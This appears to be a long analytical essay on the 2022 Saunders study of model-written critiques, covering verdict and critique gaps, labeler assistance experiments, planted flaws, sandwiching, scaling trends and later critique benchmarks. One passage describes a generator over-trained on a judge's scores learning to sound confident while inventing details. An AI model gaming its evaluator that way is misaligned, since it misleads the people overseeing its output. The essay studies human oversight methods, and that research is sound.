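Saunders and colleagues describe this as a small amount of search against the truth, which the model gets by trying out critiques it has little confidence in. They suspect it explains the negative CD gaps on some of the artificial tasks, where an oracle checked the critiques and never accepted a false one. More attempts would strengthen the effect. Eight independent critiques, each with a 20% chance of being valid, would include at least one valid critique 83% of the time. But the checker's mistakes would add up too. If a person wrongly accepted 5% of critiques of sound answers, at least one of eight would be accepted 34% of the time.

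The researchers call the search effect a real advantage of having a person involved, which is reasonable in practice, since supervision by critique would involve a person anyway. They expect the effect to become small in very large models. Checking a critique is much easier than finding one, so a large model should learn to predict which of its critiques a person would accept, and the person's check would then add little.

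If that is right, human checking would raise C more for small models than for large ones, which complicates comparisons between them. A measured CD gap that stayed the same across model sizes could then hide an improvement, because the larger models would be reaching the same result with less help from the checker. But more capable models may also write false critiques that are harder to reject, which would raise f and widen the gap. The definition of C alone isn't enough to tell which of these happens.

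### When a gap can be negative

A GD or GC gap is negative only if the judge picks the worse answer more often than the better one, because 2a(1 − a)(p − 1/2) is negative only when p is less than 1/2. A judge with no useful information picks at random, which leaves the average quality unchanged.

A negative gap can arise if developers have trained the generator too heavily on the judge's scores. Training removes the flaws that the judge detects and leaves the ones it misses or even rewards. Suppose a judge tends to overrate confident summaries, and the generator has learned to sound confident even where it has invented a detail. A high score may then indicate an invented detail, and selecting by score would yield worse summaries. The models in the 2022 study had no such training, so there was little reason to expect this problem. With a limited number of comparisons, a small negative gap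 can also arise by chance.

For critiques, the condition is that h is smaller than f, meaning people accept critiques of sound answers more often than critiques of flawed ones. This can happen if the flawed answers contain subtle errors that the critic misses, while the sound ones are long and give the critic more small things to complain about. With h = 0.30 and f = 0.40, pC is 0.45, and a model that is right 60% of the time would have a C of 57.6%.

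The CD gap has no such condition. It is negative whenever critiques select better than scores, and both may be well above chance.

Under these definitions, the GD and GC gaps measure how much a model's summaries improve when its verdicts or critiques are used to select among them. A positive GC gap therefore does not mean that a model criticizes better than it writes, since a model that writes excellent summaries and only slightly useful critiques also has a positive gap. If its critiques were useless, selecting by them would be random, so C would equal G and the GC gap would be zero, even though the model would plainly be better at generation than at critique. Only the CD gap compares two abilities at the same job, which is choosing between summaries by the same model.

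## How people graded the summaries, and what they missed

No program can grade a summary without error, so the 2022 study relied on human labelers to decide which of two summaries was better and whether a critique was valid. Any flaw the labelers overlooked is also missing from G, D and C. An experiment on helping labelers with critiques shows that they overlooked many flaws.

### Three measures of quality and a scale of severity

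Ratings from 1 to 7 give the most detail, because they can distinguish a summary with a trivial omission from one that is plainly wrong. But labelers use the numbers differently, and sometimes carelessly. Saunders and colleagues print ten randomly chosen questions from the experiment with the labelers' verdicts. One is about a story in which soldiers come to take a girl's father. A labeler had deliberately written a summary saying they take her mother. One grader called this a major flaw and gave the summary a 5. Another called it critical but gave the summary a 7, the mark for a perfect answer, presumably by mistake.

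The share of summaries without a critique doesn't depend on how each labeler interprets a score of 5. However, it doesn't measure how serious the flaws are, and it depends heavily on how carefully labelers look for them. A labeler who stops reading early will find fewer flaws, which raises the share.

Win rates avoid both problems, since a strict labeler and a lenient one can still agree on which of two summaries is better. But each comparison takes a person several minutes and yields a single preference without a reason. The labeler may have preferred a summary just because it reads more smoothly.

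For critiques, severity has four grades and doubles with each step up, so one critical flaw counts for roughly eight minor ones. Labelers did not apply the grades consistently. One labeler planted a false statement about the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and called it minor. The labeler who found it called it major, which is four times as serious on this scale. Disagreements like this directly affect C but not D, which doesn't use severity.

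### How often labelers agreed

Labelers agreed on about 75% of comparisons between answers, and on about as many comparisons between critiques. Tossing a coin would produce 50%. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each labeler finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two labelers then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For an agreement of 75%, q is about 0.85. This conversion is not in the paper. It would be too high if labelers often overlooked the same invented detail, because they would agree while both being wrong. It would be too low if many pairs of summaries were about equally good, because labelers can then disagree without either making a mistake.

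Labelers did not agree more often about critiques than about summaries. This is only weak evidence against the assumption behind supervision by critique, which is that a critique is easier to evaluate than the answer it criticizes. Labelers were ranking critiques by helpfulness, and two people can both confirm that a summary omits a date but disagree about whether the date matters.

### Finding flaws with and without help

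For the assistance experiment, Saunders and colleagues chose long passages (2,048 to 3,840 tokens) to make any effect of the help easier to see. Each question came with three summaries: one by the study's best model, one written honestly by a labeler, and one by the same labeler with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Labelers criticized each kind of summary with or without help, for a total of six conditions. Six labelers who had not seen the passage before took one condition each.

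The researchers told labelers to write as many different critiques as possible while reading only as much of the passage as necessary. Labelers had no time limit, and the researchers asked them to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time.

Labelers in the aided conditions also saw critiques by the best model. It wrote eight per summary at different temperatures, and the researchers removed duplicates and sorted the rest by helpfulness score, which the labelers could see. Labelers could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

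Labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than unaided labelers. They adopted roughly as many critiques from the model as unaided labelers wrote in total, so they must have written only about half as many of their own. Some of the adopted critiques probably replaced ones they would have thought of anyway, and some labelers may have searched less once they had the model's list.

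Help had little effect on the time they needed. Each additional critique went with about one more minute of work, and the difference between the groups disappeared once the researchers took the number of critiques into account. An earlier trial compared different amounts of help:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Critiques found per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
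| 4 | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 |
| 8 | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 |

The researchers also tried highlighting quotations that supported each critique. This saved labelers a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting the longest stretches of text that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

Unaided labelers found at least one flaw in 54% of the model's own summaries and rated them 5.6 on average, while aided labelers found at least one in 78% and rated them 4.9. If the aided labelers were right, unaided labelers found no flaws in almost a third of the flawed summaries (24 out of every 78). The true share could be higher, since aided labelers can miss flaws too.

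Aided labelers found more major and critical flaws and somewhat more false statements, but the largest increase was in minor flaws and missing information. The published samples include both useful and petty additions, and each counts as one additional flaw. In one story, the narrator and his coworker Mike work at a golf course, but the honest summary has the narrator looking for Mike at "the court". The unaided labeler gave it a 7, while the aided labeler adopted the model's correction. Another summary lists the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury, and the unaided labeler also gave it a 7. The aided labeler adopted the model's complaint that the summary does not call the Treasury the government's finance department, graded this omission as medium, and gave the summary a 5. The question was only about responsibilities, and the model had given the complaint a helpfulness score of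 0.17.

### Summaries with planted flaws

A labeler who accepts more critiques may be noticing more flaws or may be easier to persuade. The number of accepted critiques doesn't show which. Without a known right answer, a misleading critique of a good summary may look the same as a good critique of a poor one.

The deliberately misleading summaries were meant to solve this problem. Their writers had to make each one clearly wrong, but in a way that would take readers a long time to notice. For example, they could contradict a hard-to-find detail or leave out something important but easy to overlook. They also wrote down the intended critique, usually one per summary. After the experiment, the writers checked whether other labelers had found the planted flaw and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid.

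| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the planted flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of valid critiques | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

Petty complaints can't raise the first figure, because only the planted flaw counts. For the summary about Azerbaijan's ministry, a simple count of critiques would have favored the labeler who missed that flaw. The summary's writer had changed the text to claim falsely that the ministry prevents offenses by judges, though the passage gives the ministry no authority over them. The unaided labeler wrote two critiques, both about omitted duties, and missed the false claim. The aided labeler wrote only one critique, about the judges.

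A labeler who adopted every suggestion would also find the planted flaw whenever the model named it, so the share of valid critiques matters too. That share hardly changed with help, which suggests that help did not make people much less careful. They still ended up with more invalid critiques because they wrote more critiques overall. The figures in the table imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with help and 0.23 without it.

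The increase from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times its standard error if the two figures are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase in novel critiques could easily be due to chance. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Some of these flaws were not subtle. In two of the ten published samples, the writer's misleading summary was just "No answer", although the passage covered the topic, and the unaided labeler noticed both times. Leike was asked at his 2023 talk whether the planted flaws were really subtler than the model's own, and he conceded that people also plant flaws that are not difficult to find. The unaided rate of 27% is therefore probably higher than it would be for well-hidden flaws alone.

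### What missed flaws do to the gaps

Saunders and colleagues warn that missed flaws could distort all three measures of quality, particularly if labelers miss them systematically. The effect of random misses is easier to work out. As before, p is a judge's pairwise accuracy, and q is the probability that a grader recognizes the better summary. The grader will credit the judge with a correct choice if both are right or both are wrong:

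measured accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + (2q − 1)(p − 1/2)

The labelers' agreement gives an estimate of 0.85 for q, which shrinks every measured difference to 70% of its true size. If choosing by score finds the better summary 70% of the time and choosing by critique finds it 60% of the time, the measured rates will be 64% and 57%. The difference drops from 10 points to 7, but the scores stay ahead. More comparisons would reduce the noise but not the shrinkage.

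When graders miss flaws, they overstate the share of flawless summaries and understate the difference between two selection methods. If 60% of the summaries chosen by one method are flawed and 50% of those chosen by another are, and graders notice nothing wrong with 31% of the flawed ones, they will report a difference of about 7 percentage points instead of 10.

Random misses could also hide a trend, since graders may miss more of the flaws as models improve and the remaining flaws become subtler. If the true difference grew from 10 to 12 points while the shrinkage factor fell from 0.70 to 0.58, the measured difference would stay at about 7 points.

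Errors that labelers make consistently can do more damage, because the model learned from the same group of people who grade the result. In an invented example of 100 pairs of summaries, labelers grade 90 pairs correctly, and choosing by the model's scores or by its critiques finds the better summary in 63 of those 90. In each of the other ten pairs, the better-looking summary contains a false statement that labelers overlook unless somebody points it out. The model learned from their labels that such summaries are fine, so its scores favor the better-looking one. Its critiques point out the false statement, and the person checking them confirms it and chooses the other summary. A grader who doesn't see the critique then marks this choice as a mistake.

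The graders would count 73 correct choices for the scores and 63 for the critiques, when the true numbers are 63 and 73. The win-rate scale halves such differences, so the CD gap would appear to be +5 points when it was really −5.

This is the worst case for critiques. A model that learned to criticize from the same labelers would seldom name flaws that those labelers never notice. Shared habits can also favor C. If labelers generally overvalue complete lists, both the person checking the critiques and the person grading the summaries will reward complaints about missing items.

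The assistance experiment suggests that many of the misses were random. The model had learned to criticize from the same pool of labelers, so it mostly pointed out kinds of flaws that some of them had caught before. Saunders and colleagues also suspect that labelers were occasionally careless, which matters less for training. If labelers miss all kinds of flaws equally often, the critiqueability scores will be too low but still in the right order. But the experiment was unlikely to reveal flaws that the whole pool overlooks, because the model had few examples of them to learn from and labelers from the same pool chose which flaws to plant.

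### Substitutes for a known right answer

One remedy is to ask more people. In an early trial, Saunders and colleagues had labelers compare summaries with the help of critiques, and used groups of five unaided labelers as the ground truth. If each of the five is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Human critiques significantly improved the labelers' accuracy, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small and within the noise. The researchers dropped this approach because it needed too much labeling. Using five labelers also would not have corrected mistakes that all five shared.

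Leike recommends planting flaws as a general method and credits the idea to William Saunders. An experimenter takes a model's response to a real request, adds a flaw, and shows an evaluator either the original or the altered version to test whether the evaluator can find the flaw, with or without help. The experimenter then knows of at least one error, even when the task is too difficult for anyone to grade the original response with confidence. A listener objected that the alteration may leave traces, so an assistant could recognize the tampering without understanding the error. Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out, especially if an AI system had added the flaw.

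Another substitute is to have more knowledgeable people supply the right answers, and then have people with less knowledge or less time evaluate the same work with a model's help. Researchers call this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. Leike cautions that it only works on tasks that have trustworthy experts.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions to difficult problems, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. Some errors are a model's own, and others were planted. For example, in GPQA Diamond Plus, a set of advanced science questions, a model drafted the deceptive solutions and experts revised most of them to make the errors harder to detect. Recchia and colleagues compare this with the work of McAleese and colleagues, in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written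 by a model.

Models had to say whether a solution was correct and, if it was flawed, identify the error the experts had described. An updated version, *FindTheFlaws* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), reports how often the best of eight models from 2024 and 2025 identified the error:

| Dataset | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medical exam questions) | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
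| GPQA Diamond Plus (advanced science) | 69.1% | 78.5% (model with both solutions) |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics, science and finance) | 87.4% | 90.5% (model with both solutions) |
| Meta Python650 (arguments about whether code works) | 76.8% | 59.6% (programmers) |
| CELS Law | 81.9% | 58.7% (one lawyer) |
| CELS Lojban (grammar of an invented language) | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |
| CELS Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% (majority of three clinicians) |

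On GPQA Diamond Plus, OpenAI's GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. This resembles the difference between judging and criticizing in the 2022 study. But these results can't be used to calculate a CD gap, because the two tasks are scored differently and only the first includes correct solutions.

Models did worst on arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in 40.1% of these arguments, and the human experts did so in 26.4%. A measure that only checks whether the verdict is right would miss these errors.

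The experts' notes are a better standard than the labelers' opinions, but they can be disputed. In the surgery arguments, at least one of two reviewers objected to 1,077 sentences, but only one objected to 479 of them. Recchia and colleagues left these disputed sentences out of their tests. In the medical dataset, two clinicians answered each question, typically spending about half an hour on it, and for 97 of the 319 questions neither chose the official answer. The researchers excluded those questions too. The tests used a model to check whether each description matched the expert's, and it may have been biased toward certain ways of describing an error.

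The clinicians saw a model's answer to each question before giving their own. For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned them that the model had got only 20% of such questions right. After the warning, the clinician who worked on every question agreed with the model 57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%, and chose the official answer 57.6% of the time, up from 45.6%. Practice may explain part of this, and the other clinicians showed no significant change. But at least one expert seems to have trusted the model's wrong answers too much before the warning.

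## How the gaps changed with model scale

Saunders and colleagues measured G, D and C for each of their five models. On summaries, the GD and GC gaps were both positive, so choosing summaries by a model's verdicts or by its critiques gave better results than choosing at random. Both gaps may have grown slightly with scale. The CD gap was also positive, meaning that verdicts led to better choices than critiques did, but it stayed approximately constant from the weakest model to the strongest. The CD gap equals the GD gap minus the GC gap, so it can stay constant while both of those grow, provided they grow by the same amount.

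The paper graphs the gaps but does not tabulate their sizes. The win-rate scale limits how large they can be. If a model's scores always picked the better summary and its critiques were useless, D would be 75% and C 50%, a CD gap of 25 points. If graders recognized the better summary 85% of the time, the measured gap in this extreme case would be 17.5 points. Real gaps must be smaller, and they will usually change by even less from one model to the next.

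### Larger models criticized their own summaries better

The study's other main result on scale is encouraging for critiques, despite the constant CD gap. Larger models more often wrote critiques of their own summaries that labelers marked as helpful. This held both for all summaries together and for only those in which labelers had found a flaw themselves.

Larger models were better at critiquing their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. Labelers found no flaws in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, compared with more than 30% of the strongest models'. When the researchers paired critics and writers of different sizes, each critic did worse on summaries by larger models. This was true even when they counted only flawed summaries, so the remaining flaws were harder to find or explain.

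OpenAI concluded that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing. This slightly overstates the results, because the shares of helpful critiques and flawless summaries are different measures, and a 20-point gain in one isn't obviously equivalent to a 20-point gain in the other.

Even the best model's critiques were helpful substantially less often than critiques by labelers. They were better than those of an OpenAI model built from the same pre-trained model and trained to follow instructions in general, although that model did surprisingly well without any training in criticism. Saunders and colleagues see no strong reason to think that the improvement with scale is a fundamental trend, and they don't know whether it would continue if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. It might not, because a writer that learns to avoid criticism would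 first stop making the flaws that critics find easily.

### Why better critiques did not close the gap

Critiques and verdicts both improved with scale. A hypothetical example shows how critiques can improve a lot without changing the CD gap. It uses the accept-or-reject model of critiques, without grades of severity, and assumes that no two summaries are equally good.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
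|---|---|---|
| Accepted critiques of the worse summary | 30% | 60% |
| Accepted critiques of the better summary | 10% | 20% |
| Pairwise accuracy of critiques | 60% | 70% |
| Pairwise accuracy of scores | 70% | 80% |
| C (win rate) | 55% | 60% |
| D (win rate) | 60% | 65% |
| CD gap | 5 points | 5 points |

The larger model names a real flaw in the worse summary twice as often as the smaller one, which would greatly help a labeler. But its scores have improved as much as its critiques, so a supervisor who relies on the critiques would still judge summaries less accurately than the model does, by the same margin as before.

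If labelers also accepted 40% of the larger model's critiques of the better summary, instead of 20%, its critiques would be no more useful than the smaller model's for selecting the better summary, and the CD gap would be 10 points. The gain in helpful critiques of flawed summaries would be the same in both cases, so the self-critique result, though good, can't replace the comparison with verdicts.

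### Choosing among more than two summaries

Saunders and colleagues repeated the comparison with more candidates, using labelers' rankings as the standard. When they selected candidates by the model's critiqueability score, the gains from extra candidates seemed slightly greater for larger models. When they selected by critiques, the gains did not appear to increase with model size. Four candidates were consistently better than two with this method, but eight were possibly worse than four.

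Taken at face value, these curves suggest that a CD gap measured at N = 8 would widen with scale. I don't put much weight on this, because the curves are noisy and don't quite match the main result, where the GC gap may have grown slightly with model size.

A drop from four to eight candidates would be odd if labelers only made random mistakes, since extra candidates should then help a little or not at all. One possible cause is that a rejected critique counts as the least severe result. Labelers may reject a critique because the summary is sound, or because the critic missed the summary's worst flaw and complained about something else. If they reject 30% of critiques, at least one summary has a rejected critique 51% of the time with two candidates, 76% with four, and 94% with eight. Adding candidates therefore makes it more likely that the selected summary is one whose critique was rejected.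 If such summaries are on average worse than those with a confirmed but minor flaw, selection gets worse. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the drop may be noise.

### Rewriting helped only the larger models

A model can also use a critique to rewrite the summary. In the Minecraft example, the rewrite keeps the medieval kingdom but places it in the video game. Saunders and colleagues compared such rewrites with the original summaries, rewrites made without a critique, and the best of eight new summaries. The model could keep the original summary if its critiqueability score favored the original.

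Larger models' rewrites clearly beat the original summaries, whether or not the model used a critique. Smaller models' rewrites had little or no effect, and when the researchers removed the option of keeping the original, small models did exceptionally badly at rewriting from a critique. Rewriting with a critique beat rewriting without one only when the model first wrote several critiques and picked the one with the highest helpfulness score. Even then, making eight rewrites without a critique and keeping the best, which took a similar amount of computing, was possibly the stronger method. Large models could therefore act on their critiques, but they may have gained as much just from judging which rewrite was best.

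### How large a trend the study could have missed

"No trend" can mean that the CD gap stayed the same or that the measurements were too imprecise to show a change. The paper's introduction reports only a failure to find a clear trend of critiques catching up.

The error bars extend one standard error on either side, a range that contains the true value about 68% of the time. We can roughly estimate how large a change five such measurements could detect. Suppose the models are evenly spaced in scale and each CD gap has an independent standard error of s. The slope of a fitted line then has a standard error of s/√10 per step, so the total change over the four steps from the smallest model to the largest has a standard error of 4s/√10, or about 1.26s. The total change would have to be about 2.5s to reach twice its standard error.

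If s were, for illustration, 2 points of win rate, the gap would have to change by 5 points. That corresponds to 10 points of measured pairwise accuracy, or about 14 points of true accuracy if labelers recognize the better summary 85% of the time. Critiques could therefore start 14 points behind verdicts and catch up completely, and the trend would be barely distinguishable from noise.

The error bars also don't account for which models the researchers happened to have available. For many of its results, the study estimates the error bars by bootstrapping, which means recalculating a result many times on random resamples of the passages, so they reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of passages. If the pre-training data of one of the five models had included unusually many book reviews, for example, that model might criticize better than expected from its loss, and testing on more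 passages wouldn't correct for this.

The evidence is therefore strong enough to rule out a large change in the CD gap, such as critiques starting far behind verdicts and then overtaking them, but too weak to show that the gap is constant. The evidence for the gap's sign is stronger, because all five models can contribute to an estimate of the average.

### What a constant gap means when summaries improve

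One of the study's measures of quality is the share of summaries in which labelers find no flaw. On this measure, the headroom formula applies, with a as the share of flawless summaries:

CD gap = 2a(1 − a)(pD − pC)

From the weakest models to the strongest, a rises from about 15% to about 30%, and a(1 − a) rises from 0.1275 to 0.21. Exactly one summary is flawless in more of the pairs, so the judge's choice matters more often, and a smaller difference in accuracy produces the same CD gap. If the gap stayed at 2 points, for instance, verdicts would be 7.8 percentage points more accurate than critiques for the weakest models and 4.8 points more accurate for the strongest. A constant CD gap would therefore mean that the difference in accuracy had shrunk by almost 40%.

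Improvement increases the headroom while a model is right less than 50% of the time, but reduces it once the model is right most of the time, which can make a gap appear to close.

The calculation assumes that all questions were equally hard, but they were not, since some called only for an empty summary. Suppose the larger models learned to get 15% of all questions right every time, and wrote a flawless summary 17.6% of the time on the rest. Their overall share of flawless summaries would still be 30%, but only 24.7% of pairs would be mixed, compared with 25.5% for a smaller model that wrote flawless summaries 15% of the time on every question. The headroom would hardly have changed, and a constant gap would mean a roughly constant difference in accuracy. The share of flawless summaries on each question would be needed to tell which case applies.

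Win rates mostly avoid the problem. They count every pair in which one summary is better, including pairs where both are flawed, so the headroom doesn't depend on how many summaries are perfect. Ties are the exception. If labelers mark a share t of pairs as equal, the formula becomes

CD gap = (1 − t)(pD − pC)/2

Two flawless summaries are likely to tie. If all questions were equally hard, the share of pairs in which both summaries are flawless would rise from about 2% to 9% as the share of flawless summaries, a, rises from 15% to 30%. If there were no other ties, this would reduce the CD gap by about 7% for the same difference in accuracy. The headroom for increasing the share of flawless summaries, by contrast, grows by 65%.

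The win-rate results therefore count against the idea that critiques were catching up in general. They don't rule out progress on the narrower task of telling a flawless summary from a flawed one, because the two measures cover different pairs. But with so few models, it is hard to tell a difference of 7.8 percentage points from one of 4.8.

### Later studies of scale

No published study appears to have repeated the three-way measurement on summaries. Later researchers have measured only some of the gaps, mostly the one between generating and judging.

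*Mind the Gap* provides the closest parallel to the headroom problem. In its experiments, models from several families answered each mathematics question 128 times and then judged their own answers. The gap is the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers that the model rates well. This gap showed no clear trend with pre-training compute. The researchers then divided the gap on each question by the room for improvement, which is the distance between the model's accuracy and a perfect score. This relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute when the model reasoned before giving a score.

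The same study varied the writer and the judge separately. Stronger judges produced larger gaps, and stronger writers produced smaller ones because their mistakes were harder to detect. Larger models' summaries were similarly harder to criticize in 2022. The smallest models mostly had no positive gap. The gap also varied by task, staying below 1 percentage point at every size on trivia questions. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained from judging their own answers. One with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and selecting among its answers added 17 percentage points.

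Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, suggest that a gap can be a stage in learning. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout. The models learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. The gap tended to close with more training, and faster in larger models, though one small model kept its gap to the end. Further training on unrelated facts could reopen it. If summarizing works at all similarly, a model's size alone won't determine its gap, and the five models' different pre-training is a more serious complication. But summarizing depends much less on recalling facts, and neither study measured critiques.

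For summaries, Hu, Koppula and colleagues at Apple come closer in *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization* (2025). They had a 7-billion-parameter model write one-sentence summaries, check them for unsupported claims, and rewrite the faulty ones. They then trained the same model to prefer the rewrites to the originals, with no human labels.

They tried two kinds of check. In one, the model answered yes or no to whether the summary contained unsupported information, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers, much as in the critiqueability score. In the other, the model split the summary into single facts, checked each against the document, and passed the unsupported ones to the rewriting step. An automatic measure of how well the documents support the summaries gave these results:

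| Dataset | Before training | Yes-or-no check | Fact-by-fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news) | 0.701 | 0.748 | 0.761 |
| CNNDM (news) | 0.715 | 0.803 | 0.806 |
| SAMSum (conversations) | 0.437 | 0.498 | 0.523 |

The specific feedback did better on all three, but this isn't a negative CD gap. The list of unsupported facts combines many small verdicts and took more computing than a single yes or no. It also helped the model rewrite, whereas the CD gap depends only on how well critiques help to choose between summaries. The checks covered only unsupported claims, while most critiques in 2022 were about missing information.

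Hu and colleagues also tried the fact-by-fact method on models of four sizes. Those with 3 and 7 billion parameters became more faithful to the documents, but those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion became considerably less faithful. In a human evaluation on 80 news articles, annotators compared the 7-billion-parameter model's summaries from before and after training. They judged the later summary more faithful in 24% of comparisons and less faithful in 1%, and rated the rest as ties. They saw little difference in general quality.

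Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, separated the roles. They gave writing, criticizing and rewriting to models of different sizes, and changed one size at a time while keeping the other two roles at the largest size. One of their five tasks was summarizing news articles, scored by how many of the key points in a reference summary the final version covered. The table gives the difference between the best and worst scores, in percentage points, as each role's size varied:

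| Role | Qwen3 models | Gemma 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Critic | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Rewriter | 23.4 | 16.8 |

The critic's size mattered least, though for the Qwen3 models it mattered almost as much as the writer's. When Yang and colleagues graded critiques by hand, they found that the largest critic detected errors that the smallest one missed, which is consistent with the 2022 finding that larger models write more helpful critiques. But the rewriter often failed to use the extra criticism to improve the result. The study's score also counts only the key points covered, so removing a false statement would not raise it.

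Small rewriters were a problem here too. With the largest Qwen3 models in the other two roles, rewrites were worse than the original output in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and rewriter size. The researchers examined 50 failures by the smallest rewriter and found that in 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the rewriter damaged parts of the answer that were already correct.

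## Checking the result with other tasks and other critique measures

Labelers missed flaws in summaries and accepted some petty complaints about them, so their grading could account for part of the CD gap. Saunders and colleagues also measured the gaps on four artificial tasks that a program can grade without error. On summaries, they tried other ways of turning critiques into a choice, some of which involve no people. They also tested their largest model on pairs of summaries in which one was deliberately misleading.

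### Four tasks with known answers

| Task | What the model has to do | What counts as a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit, with its correct value |
| 3-SAT | Find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula | A part of the formula that the values fail to satisfy |
| Alphabetizing | Sort 18 words | A missing or extra word, or two neighboring words in the wrong order |
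| RACE | Answer two multiple-choice questions about one passage | A wrongly answered question, with the correct option |

In the paper's example for addition, the model gives 1505629 as the sum of 505579 and 900050. The correct sum is 1405629, so the critique is "Digit at index 6 should be 4", where the index counts from the right.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "g is false, or f is true, or a is true". The model must find values for the variables that make at least one alternative true in every clause. In the paper's example, the model sets g to true and both f and a to false, which breaks this clause, the clause named in the critique. The RACE questions come from a collection of reading-comprehension exams.

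The researchers chose tasks on which a critique is easier to check than an answer, and they adjusted the difficulty so that the tasks were hard but possible for most models. 3-SAT meets the first condition best, because checking an answer requires going through all the clauses, while checking a critique requires looking at only one. RACE meets it less well, at least for a human checker, because a person checking the critique "the answer to question 2 should be A" still has to read the passage and answer the question.

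The researchers' grading programs accept any valid critique. In the alphabetizing example, the model puts "evolve" before "estimate", and the critique names this pair. The list also puts "pharmaceutical" before "payable", so a critique of that pair would have been just as good.

Harder problems rarely allow such flexible grading. Recchia and colleagues present their datasets as a way to extend hand-coded oracles to more sophisticated tasks, but they require a model's explanation to match an expert's. On arguments about whether a program works, the best model scored 0.970 out of 1 at telling sound arguments from unsound ones (the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses), but only 76.8% at identifying the problem. Human programmers showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues caution that the lower scores may simply reflect how hard it is to get two evaluators to describe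 an error consistently, a problem the four artificial tasks avoid.

### Training each model on its own mistakes

Training for the artificial tasks took two rounds and needed no labelers. In the first round, each model learned from 100,000 correct answers. In the second, the researchers added 100,000 verdicts on answers from that first-round model and 50,000 critiques of the wrong answers. They chose the answers so that exactly half were wrong.

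Unlike the summarization models, which all learned from the same critiques, each model here learned to critique using its own wrong answers, so small models weren't at a disadvantage when they later critiqued their own answers. The training answers didn't perfectly match the ones tested, though. The researchers sampled the training answers at temperature 0, which made them more accurate, but measured the gaps at temperature 1, where answers would contain more random mistakes.

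The training data had twice as many verdicts as critiques, nearly the same ratio as for topic-based summaries. This imbalance could explain why verdicts did better than critiques. If it were the main cause, verdicts should do better on every task.

The researchers left out the third round, in which the summarization models had learned to predict whether a labeler would find a critique helpful. When they measured C on the artificial tasks, the program, rather than a person, checked whether each critique was valid.

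### The sign of the gap depended on the task

The GD and GC gaps were positive on the artificial tasks, except where a model could not do the task at all. In that case every answer is wrong, and no judge can improve on the average by choosing between two of them. The CD gap differed from task to task:

| Task | Who checked the critiques | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Labelers | Positive |
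| 3-SAT | Program | Positive |
| Addition | Program | Negative |
| RACE | Program | Negative |
| Alphabetizing | Program | Negative according to the appendix |

The entry for alphabetizing is uncertain. In their main results, Saunders and colleagues name only addition and RACE as having a negative gap, but when they refer back to these results in the appendix, they add alphabetizing without explaining why. The gap may have been small, or its sign may have varied between models.

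Saunders and colleagues saw no consistent trend in the CD gap as models got larger. The gap may have decreased on most of the artificial tasks and increased on RACE. They link the exception to how well critiques already worked on RACE, where the results were close to what an oracle would get by choosing between the answers itself.

The negative gaps make these trends hard to interpret. A decrease on 3-SAT means that critiques were catching up with verdicts. Critiques were already ahead on addition and RACE, so a decrease on addition would mean that they moved further ahead, and an increase on RACE would mean that verdicts were catching up. That would make sense for RACE, since critiques near the maximum score have little room to improve. But if the researchers meant the size of the gap regardless of its sign, the critiques' lead would have shrunk on addition and grown on RACE.

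Changes in headroom could also produce a trend, because any gap, positive or negative, shrinks once a model gets most of its answers right.

Saunders and colleagues conclude that the gaps are specific to each task and that it is unclear whether the CD gap can be closed in general. The results support this conclusion, but not a general rule that models judge better than they criticize.

### How critiques can beat the same model's verdicts

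Saunders and colleagues suspect that the search effect explains why a model's critiques could lead to better choices than its own scores. The program discards every false critique, but D's scores get no similar check. This would make no difference if the scores were perfect, but the models' verdicts did not always match the labels they were trained to predict.

A little arithmetic shows how much the help is worth. The pairwise accuracy of critiques is 1/2 + (h − f)/2, where h and f are the shares of accepted critiques of the worse and the better answer. With an oracle as the checker, f is zero. Critiques therefore beat the scores whenever h is greater than 2pD − 1, where pD is the pairwise accuracy of the scores:

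| Pairwise accuracy of the scores | Valid critiques of wrong answers needed for a tie |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 80% |

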